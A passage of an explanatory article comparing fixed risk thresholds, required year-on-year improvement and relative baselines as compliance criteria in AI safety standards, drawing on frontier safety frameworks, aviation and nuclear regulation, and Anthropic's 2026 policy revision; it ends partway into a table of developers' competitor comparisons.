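# Fixed thresholds and required improvement as compliance criteria in AI safety standards

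## Fixed limits, required improvement and comparison with a baseline

AI safety standards contain compliance criteria, which are rules for deciding, from a measurement or estimate of risk, whether a developer has done enough. A criterion can set a level that the risk must stay below. It can also require the risk to fall over time, whatever its level, or require the system to be no more dangerous than something else, such as a person doing the same job or the developer's model from last year. Regulators of air, water and railways have written rules of all three kinds, and AI developers and legislators now have to choose among them. The choice matters because a system with a given measured risk can satisfy some of these rules and break others.

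### Five criteria applied to one chatbot

A *fixed threshold* (or fixed limit) is a level $L$, stated in advance, that the measured risk $X_t$ in year $t$ must not cross, whatever its past value. Civil aviation uses such limits. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the American limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing.

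A *directional criterion* requires improvement over time. The strict form sets a rate $r$, and each year's risk must be lower than the previous year's by at least that fraction. A weaker form sets no rate and requires only some fall, however small. The mildest version, a *no-deterioration duty*, only forbids an increase in risk.

A *relative criterion* requires the system to be no worse than a named comparison, $X_{ref}$. One example from European transport regulation is GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". It forbids a new system more dangerous than the existing state of the art (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, 2025).

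A hypothetical chatbot gave 12 harmful answers per million conversations last year and gives 10 this year. The fixed limit is 5, the required improvement is 25% a year, and the baseline is a rival chatbot that gives 15.

| Criterion | Notation | Score needed | Result at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | $X_t \le L$ | 5 or less | Fails |
| Stated rate of improvement | $X_t \le (1-r)X_{t-1}$ | 9 or less | Fails |
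| Bare direction | $X_t < X_{t-1}$ | below 12 | Passes |
| No deterioration | $X_t \le X_{t-1}$ | 12 or less | Passes |
| Relative | $X_t \le X_{ref}$ | 15 or less | Passes |

The directional criteria in the table can be ranked by strictness, since a chatbot that meets the stated rate also meets the bare direction, and one that meets the bare direction has not got worse. The fixed limit and the relative criterion have no place in that ranking, because their strictness depends entirely on the number or comparison chosen. A very safe chatbot that slipped from 2 harmful answers per million to 3 would meet the limit of 5 but fail all the year-on-year tests. If the limit were 20 instead of 5, the original chatbot would pass it comfortably.

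$X_t$ is also a noisy measurement, because harmful answers are rare. If the developer reviews a million conversations each year and harmful answers occur independently, the difference between two yearly counts of this size has a standard deviation of about 4.7. A fall from 12 to 10 is well within that, so the chatbot may have passed on the bare direction by chance. Its failure on the fixed limit is harder to attribute to chance, because a chatbot with a true rate of exactly 5 would show 10 or more in only about 3% of years.

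### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the baseline

A relative criterion needs a *baseline*, a starting value or other comparison for measuring improvement or added risk. A system's total risk is its *absolute risk*, and the difference between that and the baseline is its *marginal risk*, $X_t - X_{ref}$ in the notation above. A strict relative criterion requires the marginal risk to be zero or less, but AI developers' policies often tolerate a small increase.

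Developers have a practical reason to measure risk relative to a baseline. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody has good data on their absolute probability, but researchers can run tests that compare two models, or people with and without a model. Williams and colleagues list four baselines in use or under discussion for advanced AI: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

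Different baselines can give very different results, and the important distinction is between fixed and moving baselines. OpenAI's main threshold for biological risk measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, so its baseline is fixed. Microsoft compares its models with currently available tools and information, including models that anyone can download, so its baseline changes with every new release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls the two kinds "pre-AI" and "post-AI" and finds that developers don't consistently specify which one they use.

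A moving baseline lets absolute risk grow even while every model passes. If a rule allows each new model to add 2% to the existing risk, ten consecutive models can comply and together raise the total by about 22%. Against a baseline frozen before the first release, the second of these models would already fail. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls this "risk creep". Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) also criticizes frozen baselines, because they could handicap a careful developer whose rivals continue with weaker safeguards, and because threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI.

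### When a required trend amounts to a limit

A stated rate of improvement is closer to a fixed limit than it looks. If the chatbot starts at 12 and must improve by 25% every year, the rule allows it 9 after one year, 6.75 after two, 5.06 after three and 3.8 after four. In general, after $T$ years of compliance,

$$X_T \le (1-r)^T X_0$$

and the right-hand side is a number that anyone can work out on the first day. A regulator who wants the chatbot below 5 within four years can write a limit of 5 that takes effect in year four, or can write this trend. The trend adds some intermediate deadlines.

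The equivalence doesn't hold without the rate. A chatbot that goes from 12 to 11, then 10.5, then 10.25, halving the step each year, always improves but never reaches 10. The equivalence also requires a deadline. If a developer must cut harmful answers by 60% but has no date to do it by, no inspector can ever show that it has broken the rule.

The choice of baseline also matters, because when each year's target is calculated from the previous year's result, missing one target loosens the next. If the chatbot reaches only 11 in the first year, against a target of 9, the second-year target becomes 8.25 instead of the originally scheduled 6.75. Later targets are also looser, even if the developer meets every one of them. Calculating all the cuts from the original 12 removes this advantage.

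The same logic applies to relative criteria. A comparison with the world of 2023 is a fixed limit, provided that somebody has measured the 2023 level. A comparison with competitors' current products implies no limit, since those products can get worse. The dispute between supporters of limits and supporters of required improvement is therefore mostly about criteria that lack a rate, a deadline or a fixed baseline. When a criterion has all of these, the remaining disagreement is over how demanding the numbers should be, which supporters of fixed limits also debate among themselves.

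### Rates and totals

The invented chatbot's score is a rate, harmful answers per million conversations. A quantity divided by activity is an *intensity measure*, and it can fall while the total harm rises. If the chatbot held 100 million conversations last year and 200 million this year, a fall in its rate from 12 per million to 10 per million would still mean a rise in harmful answers from 1,200 to 2,000.

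OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that an update had made undesired answers 65% to 80% less frequent across several mental health topics. It also estimated that 0.15% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A news report, The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, multiplied that share by roughly 800 million weekly users and got about 1.2 million people a week. This figure counts people in difficulty, and OpenAI published no count of undesired answers. After a 65% cut in their frequency, the total number of undesired answers would return to its old level if the number of such conversations grew to about 2.9 times what it was.

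The size of an improvement also depends on the baseline. The 65% figure for conversations about psychosis and mania comes from production traffic and uses the August 2025 version of GPT-5 as its baseline. Clinicians who rated answers to especially hard conversations found 39% fewer undesired answers than with GPT-4o, an older model. Neither figure is wrong, but they use different baselines and methods, so a rule that required only "improvement" would let the developer report either. OpenAI warns that later measurements may not be directly comparable with these because its definitions and tools keep changing. This is a problem for any criterion, but most of all for a year-on-year one, which needs two comparable measurements every time.

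Whether to regulate a rate or a total depends on the harm. Williams and colleagues expect accidents, such as bad health advice or help with a suicide attempt, to grow with the number of users, so a falling accident rate doesn't show whether the total is falling too. The choice between a rate and a total is separate from the choice between a fixed limit and a trend. Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour is a fixed limit on a rate, and it permits twice as many disasters if airlines fly twice as many hours.

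### Capability thresholds and risk acceptance criteria

Much of the debate about AI standards concerns *frontier safety frameworks*, which are developers' published policies for managing severe risks from their most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or with attacks on critical infrastructure. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and more companies published frameworks afterwards. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that helped to introduce the idea, counted twelve companies with a framework by December 2025. Williams and colleagues count thirteen because they include the Shanghai AI Lab.

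Nine of the twelve frontier AI safety policies METR reviewed contain *capability thresholds*, levels of model ability that trigger further duties. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A capability threshold is stated in advance, as a fixed limit is, but crossing it is not a violation. The developer must then add safeguards and decide whether the remaining (*residual*) risk is low enough to go ahead. The rule for that decision is the *risk acceptance criterion*.

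The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes "enabling capability thresholds" from "acceptable training or deployment thresholds", and its survey of members' policies shows that the acceptance rules are much vaguer. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon requires safeguards that "appropriately mitigate" it. Koessler and colleagues instead count a capability threshold as a type of risk acceptance criterion, because it states a condition for proceeding: the model must either be below the threshold or have adequate safeguards. That classification is fair, but whether safeguards are adequate depends on how much risk is acceptable, which a capability threshold cannot determine.

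Developers base thresholds on capabilities because they can test for them. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common type and as a compromise, since capabilities are closer to actual harm than the amount of computing power used in training and easier to measure than the probability of a disaster. Capabilities are still only loosely linked to harm. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that these thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect outside circumstances that change its probability, such as who the likely attackers are.

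OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. This definition is at least a partial statement of tolerable risk, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no explicit link between it and the capability thresholds, and gave the company 16% for setting a risk tolerance. The problem seems to be general. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compared frameworks with international standards and found that frameworks often leave the definition of risk and the reasons for a threshold implicit.

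### Duties on outcomes and duties on management

Compliance criteria for AI appear in voluntary frameworks like these, in technical standards and in statutes. A framework binds its author only as far as the author chooses, unless a law requires more. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish technical standards, which companies adopt by choice or because a customer or regulator expects them to. A statute applies whether or not the developer agrees to it.

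So far, the criteria have not developed from company promises into numbers in law, because most of the standards and statutes regulate management processes rather than outcomes. All five criteria in the table are duties on outcomes because they concern $X_t$. A duty on management processes concerns what the organisation does, for instance whether it identifies its risks, sets criteria, keeps records and reviews them. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, is of this type. The chatbot's developer could hold and document every review that such a standard calls for and still comply while harmful answers rose from 10 per million to 20.

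California's law on advanced AI, Senate Bill 53, sets a duty of this type. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines its own thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. In Europe, developers can use a voluntary code of practice to meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. Within that code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to describe and justify their risk acceptance criteria, and to use those criteria to decide whether to proceed with a model.

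Duties like these still include some requirements on outcomes. The words "comply with" in the Californian text make a company's own threshold legally binding. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that under the European code developers choose how much risk is acceptable, but must set the level beforehand and cannot adjust it to suit a model that is ready for release. They can still revise the framework itself, with a changelog that records how and why.

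## The case for fixed limits

Supporters of fixed limits start from the harm a society is prepared to risk and work back to what a developer may do. Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, make this argument in detail for advanced AI. They call the limit a *risk threshold*, which consists of a severity of harm and the highest acceptable probability of harm that severe.

### A severity and a probability

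For a harm of severity $S$ and a period $T$, such a limit has the form

$$P(\text{harm of at least } S \text{ within } T) \le p$$

and somebody has to choose $S$, $T$ and $p$ before looking at the system's results. In one of Koessler and colleagues' examples, a model must not raise the probability that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They leave both amounts blank.

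Regulators often set a maximum probability for each of several levels of severity, with lower limits for larger accidents. The Dutch nuclear regulator accepts an accident with 10 deaths at a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year, one with 100 deaths at 1 in 10 million, and one with 1,000 deaths at 1 in a billion. Each tenfold increase in deaths cuts the permitted probability a hundredfold, so the rule is much stricter about one large accident than about many small ones with the same expected death toll.

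The numerical limit also depends on which harms it covers. American rocket launches once had three separate limits of 30 in a million, for debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three harms combined, which is about the sum of the old limits. For AI, the time period is hard to choose, since a limit on risk over twelve months would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to build.

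Where AI adds to an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the added risk. They want the increase measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Measuring added risk again requires choosing between a pre-AI and a post-AI baseline, and they leave that choice open.

### How designers work back from the number

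Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour applies to each type of failure separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the arithmetic. The overall objective is less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. A typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and dividing the objective equally among them gives

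$$\frac{10^{-7}}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

Manufacturers cannot confirm a limit of one failure in a billion flight hours by flying the aircraft, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead take one failure condition at a time and reason back to the faults, errors and weather that could produce it. The Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, calls this approach "deductive" or "top-down" (FAA, 1982). Suppose an aircraft loses steering only if two independent systems fail in the same hour. If each fails once in 50,000 hours, the probability that both fail in a given hour is 4 in 10 billion, which is within the limit. If each fails once in 10,000 hours, the probability is ten times the limit, and the designer needs better parts or a third system.

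The multiplication is valid only if the two systems are independent, and the regulator doesn't trust it completely. FAA (1988) told designers to assume that any single component could fail on any flight, however unlikely the failure, and to make sure that the aircraft could still land safely. The current guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), is voluntary, and a manufacturer may propose another way to show compliance with the underlying regulation.

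British nuclear regulation limits the risk of death to a member of the public. According to Koessler and colleagues, a risk above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". American nuclear regulators instead consult their safety goals when deciding whether all plants need a new safety requirement. The regulator does the reasoning about probabilities in advance, and operators then have to meet the requirement.

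### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend a method close to the American nuclear one. A company or regulator first sets the risk threshold. It then maps the steps from an AI model's abilities to harm, and uses this *risk model* to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold. The company or regulator also uses the risk model to identify which safeguards would bring the risk back down.

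In a hypothetical example, a regulator allows an AI model to add at most 1 in 10,000 per year to the probability of a biological attack that kills a thousand people. Twenty groups a year attempt such an attack, each with a 10 in a million chance of success without AI. If the model raises each group's chance by $\Delta q$, it adds about $20 \times \Delta q$ to the annual risk, so the largest permitted increase per group is 5 in a million. A model that raises a group's chance above 15 in a million therefore needs safeguards. If the safeguards prevent 90% of the groups from getting any help, the permitted increase for the rest is ten times larger, and the developer may release a model that raises their chance to 60 in a million.

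The developer can check compliance without observing an attack, by testing how much further people get with the model than without it and comparing the result with the threshold. But the threshold depends heavily on the number of groups, which laboratory tests can't measure. With 200 groups instead of 20, the permitted increase without safeguards falls from 5 in a million to 0.5 in a million.

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for starting with a risk limit despite this. A risk limit concerns the harm itself, so it can correct a capability threshold that covers harmless models. It lets regulators express different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and avoid spending heavily on one while neglecting another, although Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would achieve this. A limit also ties the estimate to a decision, so the company can't simply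 file it away. It leaves engineers free to find better safeguards than those known when the rule was written. And it sets the acceptable level of risk before the company has a finished model and a strong incentive to call that model's risk acceptable.

They also consider the objection that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its developer to be responsible for all the consequences. They reply that a regulator can restrict the limit to certain effects, such as single events that cause large-scale harm where no other company stands between the developer and the user. That seems a sufficient answer for catastrophes, but it leaves out much everyday harm.

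Their position is more cautious than the phrase "fixed limit" suggests. They want companies to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds, which are easier to test. Risk thresholds should "inform" where capability thresholds are set, but not determine it. A company could keep a capability threshold that its own risk estimates suggest is too lenient if it had good reason to distrust the estimates or if the capability had large benefits. They would give risk thresholds a greater role as estimates improve.

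### What developers have promised and written

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. According to the UK government, which announced the promises, a company that could not keep risks below its thresholds would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The frameworks setting out these thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

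The companies' promise appears to set a fixed limit with a duty to stop, but each company may define its thresholds by capabilities, safeguards or the circumstances of deployment as well as by estimates of risk. A company can therefore keep the promise without stating a probability.

OpenAI's score of 16% for setting a risk tolerance comes from a larger grading exercise at SaferAI, a research organisation. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework never mentioned the subject and up to 100% for a complete and specific commitment. Wording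 such as "may consider" lowered the score. One researcher gave the first score on each criterion, and two others checked the results for consistency.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51% overall, but only 28% for risk analysis and evaluation, the area that includes acceptance criteria.

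Meta scored highest for setting a risk tolerance, at 22%, followed by OpenAI. xAI scored 13%, and the other nine companies scored below 10%. None of the twelve stated a maximum probability for a harm of a given severity. xAI specified a severity, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, but no probability. No company described a process for choosing its tolerance, and no framework set a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

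These grades should be read with caution. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the published frameworks, so a company with good but undocumented practices scores badly. They also gave credit for having a threshold even if the company had set it far too high. Their benchmark is deliberately demanding and comes from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, and others. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. But the absence of probabilities doesn't depend on the scoring, and readers can check it in the twelve documents.

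The April 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues, which lists the unsolved problems at each standard stage of risk management, reaches a similar conclusion. Safety-critical industries compare the severity and likelihood of harm with a level set in advance, while AI developers mostly use a capability threshold instead. This makes it harder for developers to justify how strong their safeguards should be, because they have not tied the safeguards to a particular kind of accident. Developers also apply the thresholds inconsistently. Some don't release a model that crosses one, while others add a further set of safeguards.

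Ziosi and colleagues classify each problem by its cause. They attribute the missing acceptance criteria to a mismatch with established risk management, which supports the advocates of limits because other industries know how to write such criteria. They attribute the difficulty of building complete risk models to a lack of scientific consensus. A regulator could supply the missing criteria by choosing a number, but the number would be hard to apply until researchers had made progress on risk models.

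### Bad starting points and new companies

A fixed limit has the advantage that, unlike required improvement, it isn't more lenient towards systems that start out worse. A chatbot that gives 100 harmful answers per million conversations and improves by 25% a year complies with the improvement rule from the first year, but takes eleven years to get below 5 per million. It would fail a fixed limit of 5 immediately.

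Somebody must then defend the choice of 5, which critics of limits regard as a value judgement that no measurement can settle. It involves the value of a life, the interests of future generations and the right degree of caution under uncertainty. Existing practice gives little guidance. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths varied by industry and country from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere. Maritime regulators did try to compare risks and benefits systematically, but they measured benefits by company revenue, which would miss much of the value of, for example, a scientific discovery made with AI.

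Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make this judgement whenever they release a model, but without stating it. They would prefer regulators to make it, since the public bears the risk and companies have an incentive to accept too much risk. This is a persuasive argument for stating some level openly, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two levels that differ by a factor of 100,000. A required rate of improvement also involves this judgement, because requiring 25% a year implies a view about how much harm is tolerable in the meantime.

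Fixed limits also treat new companies and established ones alike. A new developer has no previous year to improve on, so under a year-on-year rule its first model faces no test and sets the baseline for the second. A fixed limit applies to the first model on the day of its release. But the permitted risks add up across developers. If ten developers each use their full allowance of 1 in 10,000 per year, and the risks are independent, the total risk is about 1 in 1,000 per year.

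Aviation handles the same problem by dividing a total risk limit among an assumed 100 failure conditions. An AI regulator could divide a limit for the whole industry among developers, but it would have to guess how many there will be or reduce every developer's share whenever a new one enters. Developers have barely begun the simpler task of adding up the different risks of a single model. Ziosi and colleagues find that frameworks often omit the criteria for adding up risks or leave them implicit, and that it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

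### Stopping, and showing that a company has broken the rule

A fixed limit can require a company to stop, whereas a company that only has to improve can continue as long as it can make its product slightly safer, however dangerous the product remains. The Seoul promise depends on this power to require a stop, but few frameworks reproduce it convincingly. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 50% on their criterion for halting development when safeguards fall short. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI received that score. Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026, and xAI had said only that it "may temporarily" shut a system down.

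If the risk estimate is wrong, stopping deprives the public of a useful model for no benefit. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose a weaker rule, in which crossing a risk threshold might oblige the company to run further tests or to notify its board or the regulator, who could have a veto. That is sensible given how unreliable the estimates are, but it gives up much of the advantage of a fixed limit, because a dangerous model that crosses the threshold might not be stopped.

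The remaining argument is that an outsider can tell when a company has broken a limit. This works well for the chatbot, where anyone with the data can compare 10 with 5, but badly for catastrophes. If the true risk were 1% a year, a hundred times a limit of 1 in 10,000, there would still be about a 90% chance of no catastrophe in a decade, so an outsider watching events would probably see nothing wrong. The outsider would have to detect the breach from the risk estimate, which the company itself usually produces.

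Opponents can therefore argue that a limit on rare catastrophes is unenforceable. Koessler and colleagues accept that the lack of reliable estimates is the main weakness of risk thresholds. Risk is hard to estimate because there are few past incidents and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. The necessary information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about possible attackers. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Ziosi and colleagues add that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false impression of precision.

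Advocates answer that regulators can make their own estimates, or require companies to use separate assessors for each step of an attack so that no single assessor controls the final figure. Data on near misses and small-scale harm would also help. Aviation offers a precedent for cases in which the probability is unknown. The FAA exempts certain evacuation equipment from its general failure rule because too many factors can lead to an evacuation, and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. A regulator that cannot estimate the risk of an AI-enabled attack could similarly specify a level of capability and the safeguards required at that level.

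Developers can also add a safety margin. In the biological example, the developer could require safeguards once a group's chance reached 12 in a million instead of 15, in case the tests had understated the model's abilities. The European code of practice requires such margins, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave them out. A margin of this size would also be too small to cover errors in the estimated number of attackers, which could be off by a factor of ten.

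The aviation comparison is weakest here. Aircraft parts fail often enough for engineers to measure their reliability, and unlike attackers, they don't adapt to safeguards. Risk estimates for AI misuse are therefore unlikely to be good enough soon for an outsider to prove a breach of a probability limit.

Capability thresholds are more promising for this purpose if companies write them precisely. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement includes achieving a generational model improvement in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. An auditor with access to the company's records could check that. But Stelling and colleagues scored eight of the twelve companies at 10% or less for quantitative thresholds. Most frameworks use phrases such as "meaningful uplift", and an outsider cannot show that a company has crossed a threshold worded so vaguely.

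## The case for improvement targets and relative baselines

Supporters of improvement targets and relative baselines argue that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, which supporters of fixed limits concede. They would rather judge a developer by things it can observe, either whether its new model is safer than its old one or how much danger the model adds to what people can already get elsewhere. Anthropic has made the most detailed case of this kind. In February 2026 it replaced a policy based on absolute levels of risk with one that relies much more on public goals and comparisons with competitors.

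### Measuring a difference instead of a total

In the earlier biological example, the annual risk was roughly $N \times q$, where $q$ is each group's chance of success and $N$ is the number of groups, which laboratory tests can't measure. In a comparison between two models, the unknown number cancels:

$$\frac{N q_{new}}{N q_{old}} = \frac{q_{new}}{q_{old}}$$

If the old model gives each group of attackers a 20 in a million chance of success and the new one, with better safeguards, gives each a 15 in a million chance, the risk has fallen by a quarter, whether there are 20 groups or 200. This holds only if the number of groups, $N$, is the same for both models, and a cheaper or more famous model may attract more attackers. The ratio also doesn't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

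*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) explains why the total risk from AI is hard to estimate. American nuclear regulators assess only accidents that could damage the reactor core, and drug regulators look at health indicators they choose in advance. AI could contribute to a far wider range of harms, and the worst of them involve systems that don't exist yet. To quantify the biological risk, a developer would need to know which weapons AI can help with, which attackers it helps and by how much, and which safeguards would stop them. Karnofsky suspects that nobody will have well-grounded answers until there are systems that clearly pose the danger.

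Differences are easier to measure than totals, but they are still hard to measure for catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2026) describes an extensive laboratory trial that it supported to find out how dangerous its models' biological knowledge was. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the study ended. The measurement argument is therefore strong for frequent harms, such as the chatbot's harmful answers, but only moderately strong for rare ones.

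### Limits that go out of date

Karnofsky estimates that developers could wait decades if they write no rules until risk management is mature. He rejects both policies that people have drawn from this, halting AI development until the methods are ready and leaving it unrestricted until then. He proposes that companies write safety rules as they write software, by publishing a rough version early, finding its faults and revising it. On this approach, critics should complain less about missing rigour and more about companies that seldom revise their frameworks or never resolve the open questions in them.

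Karnofsky later led the development of Anthropic's 2026 policy, and the company's record gives his argument some support. In October 2024 Anthropic added a capability threshold for models that can speed up AI research. It split the threshold in two in March 2025, merged it into one in February 2026, and redefined it in April and again in July. The July revision clarified that AI tools do not cross the threshold if they make research much faster but other factors keep overall progress constant. Anthropic concedes in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A legislature that had written the 2024 wording into law would have had to amend it four times in less than two years to keep up.

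But this is an argument for revising rules, which a regulator could do without requiring risk to fall, for example by setting a fixed limit and reviewing it every year. Frequent revision may also leave outsiders unable to tell whether a company's models became safer or its definitions changed.

### Incentives on either side of a limit

A fixed limit gives a developer no reason to improve further once it complies. If the limit is 5 harmful answers per million conversations, a chatbot with 4 already complies, and its developer gains nothing under the rule by reducing the rate to 1. A required improvement of 25% a year would oblige the same developer to reduce the rate to 3 next year and 2.25 the year after.

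A limit can also be so hard to meet that a company required to reach it or stop has little reason to pursue partial progress. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, on protecting a model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to copy it. RAND judged that its highest security standard, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" to meet. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of goals it considers ambitious but achievable. It has also promised a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works considerably better than its own and costs no more to implement, although it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. This second promise is a relative criterion based on the best company in the industry.

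Developers do have some incentive to go below a limit. Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and can put a company ahead of future regulation. Anthropic's own best example also counts partly against its argument. The company credits its old policy with pushing it to build classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. That policy made the safeguards a condition of launching a model, so a fixed requirement produced the improvement. The requirement worked because Anthropic could meet it. A year-on-year target can also discourage progress through the ratchet effect, in which a good result this year makes next year's target harder.

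### The temptation not to declare

Under Anthropic's old policy, a model that crossed a capability threshold needed stronger safeguards, and the company was to pause if it couldn't provide them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports the company's view that this gave it a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, and that the incentive grew as the consequences became more burdensome.

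Companies can act on that temptation when the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that it is high either. Suppose the evidence suggests a 50% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. The company can easily afford to declare that it has if the extra safeguards cost 10 million dollars, but if the declaration means a pause that costs 5 billion, managers have a strong reason to keep asking for more tests.

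Companies' declarations fit this account. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them, and the company describes their cost as reasonable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of OpenAI's two levels. The declaration committed OpenAI to stronger safeguards but did not rule out a release. These cases suggest that developers will declare a crossing when they can bear the consequences, but the cases cannot show how often a developer has left a crossing undeclared.

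Anthropic's remedy is to weaken the link between the assessment and the penalty. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months and promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even where it contributes little to the total. Williams and Freund welcome the reports but doubt that they can replace a pause. They expect that the public would react much less strongly if Anthropic reported an unacceptable risk and released the model anyway than if it paused. The company also still judges most of its own progress.

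Williams and Freund note that under a relative criterion, a company relying on its competitors' lower standards has a reason to argue that its added risk is small even when it isn't. So the non-declaration argument counts against any burdensome rule that a company applies to itself, whether the rule sets a fixed limit or a comparison, and an independent assessor would help in either case.

### Restraint while rivals continue

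Anthropic says its main reason for the new policy is a collective action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, so one company's restraint may not reduce that risk and may even increase it.

The invented chatbot shows when this can happen. Its developer produces $a = 10$ harmful answers per million conversations and a rival produces $b = 15$. If the developer withdraws its product and a share $s$ of the conversations moves to the rival, harm falls only if

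$$s\,b < a, \quad \text{that is,} \quad s < \frac{a}{b}$$

The developer's chatbot gives 1,000 harmful answers a year across 100 million conversations. If every conversation moved to the rival, the number would rise to 1,500, but if only half did, it would fall to 750. The critical share is two-thirds, at which the number would stay at 1,000. The argument for continuing therefore depends on how many users would switch and how much worse the rival is, and a company that wants to continue has an interest in overestimating both.

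Anthropic also argues that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and influence policy. The company says that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. The argument is convenient for a company that sells AI models, but Williams and Freund, who don't work for one, agree that the problem is real. They object to Anthropic's conclusion because they think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved governments to act. They also think that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. They report that Karnofsky's answer is that sufficient regulation doesn't look likely.

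Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. These are models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

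Williams and Freund describe this as a reversal of the baseline. The old policy started from strong safeguards and allowed Anthropic to lower them if competitors had weaker ones. The new policy starts from a lower level and raises it if competitors do well or Anthropic is ahead. With perfect information, the two policies could lead to much the same safeguards. But when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, its safeguards stay at the starting level, which is lower under the new policy. Anthropic expects to lack this information often, so the starting point will matter a great deal.

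The company has added reporting and approval requirements to compensate. If it considers the industry-wide risk high but proceeds partly because its own models add little to it, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

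### What six frameworks allow

Like Anthropic, other developers made their safeguards depend on their competitors. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found explicit or implicit comparisons of this kind in six frameworks.

| Developer | Comparison, as of October 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
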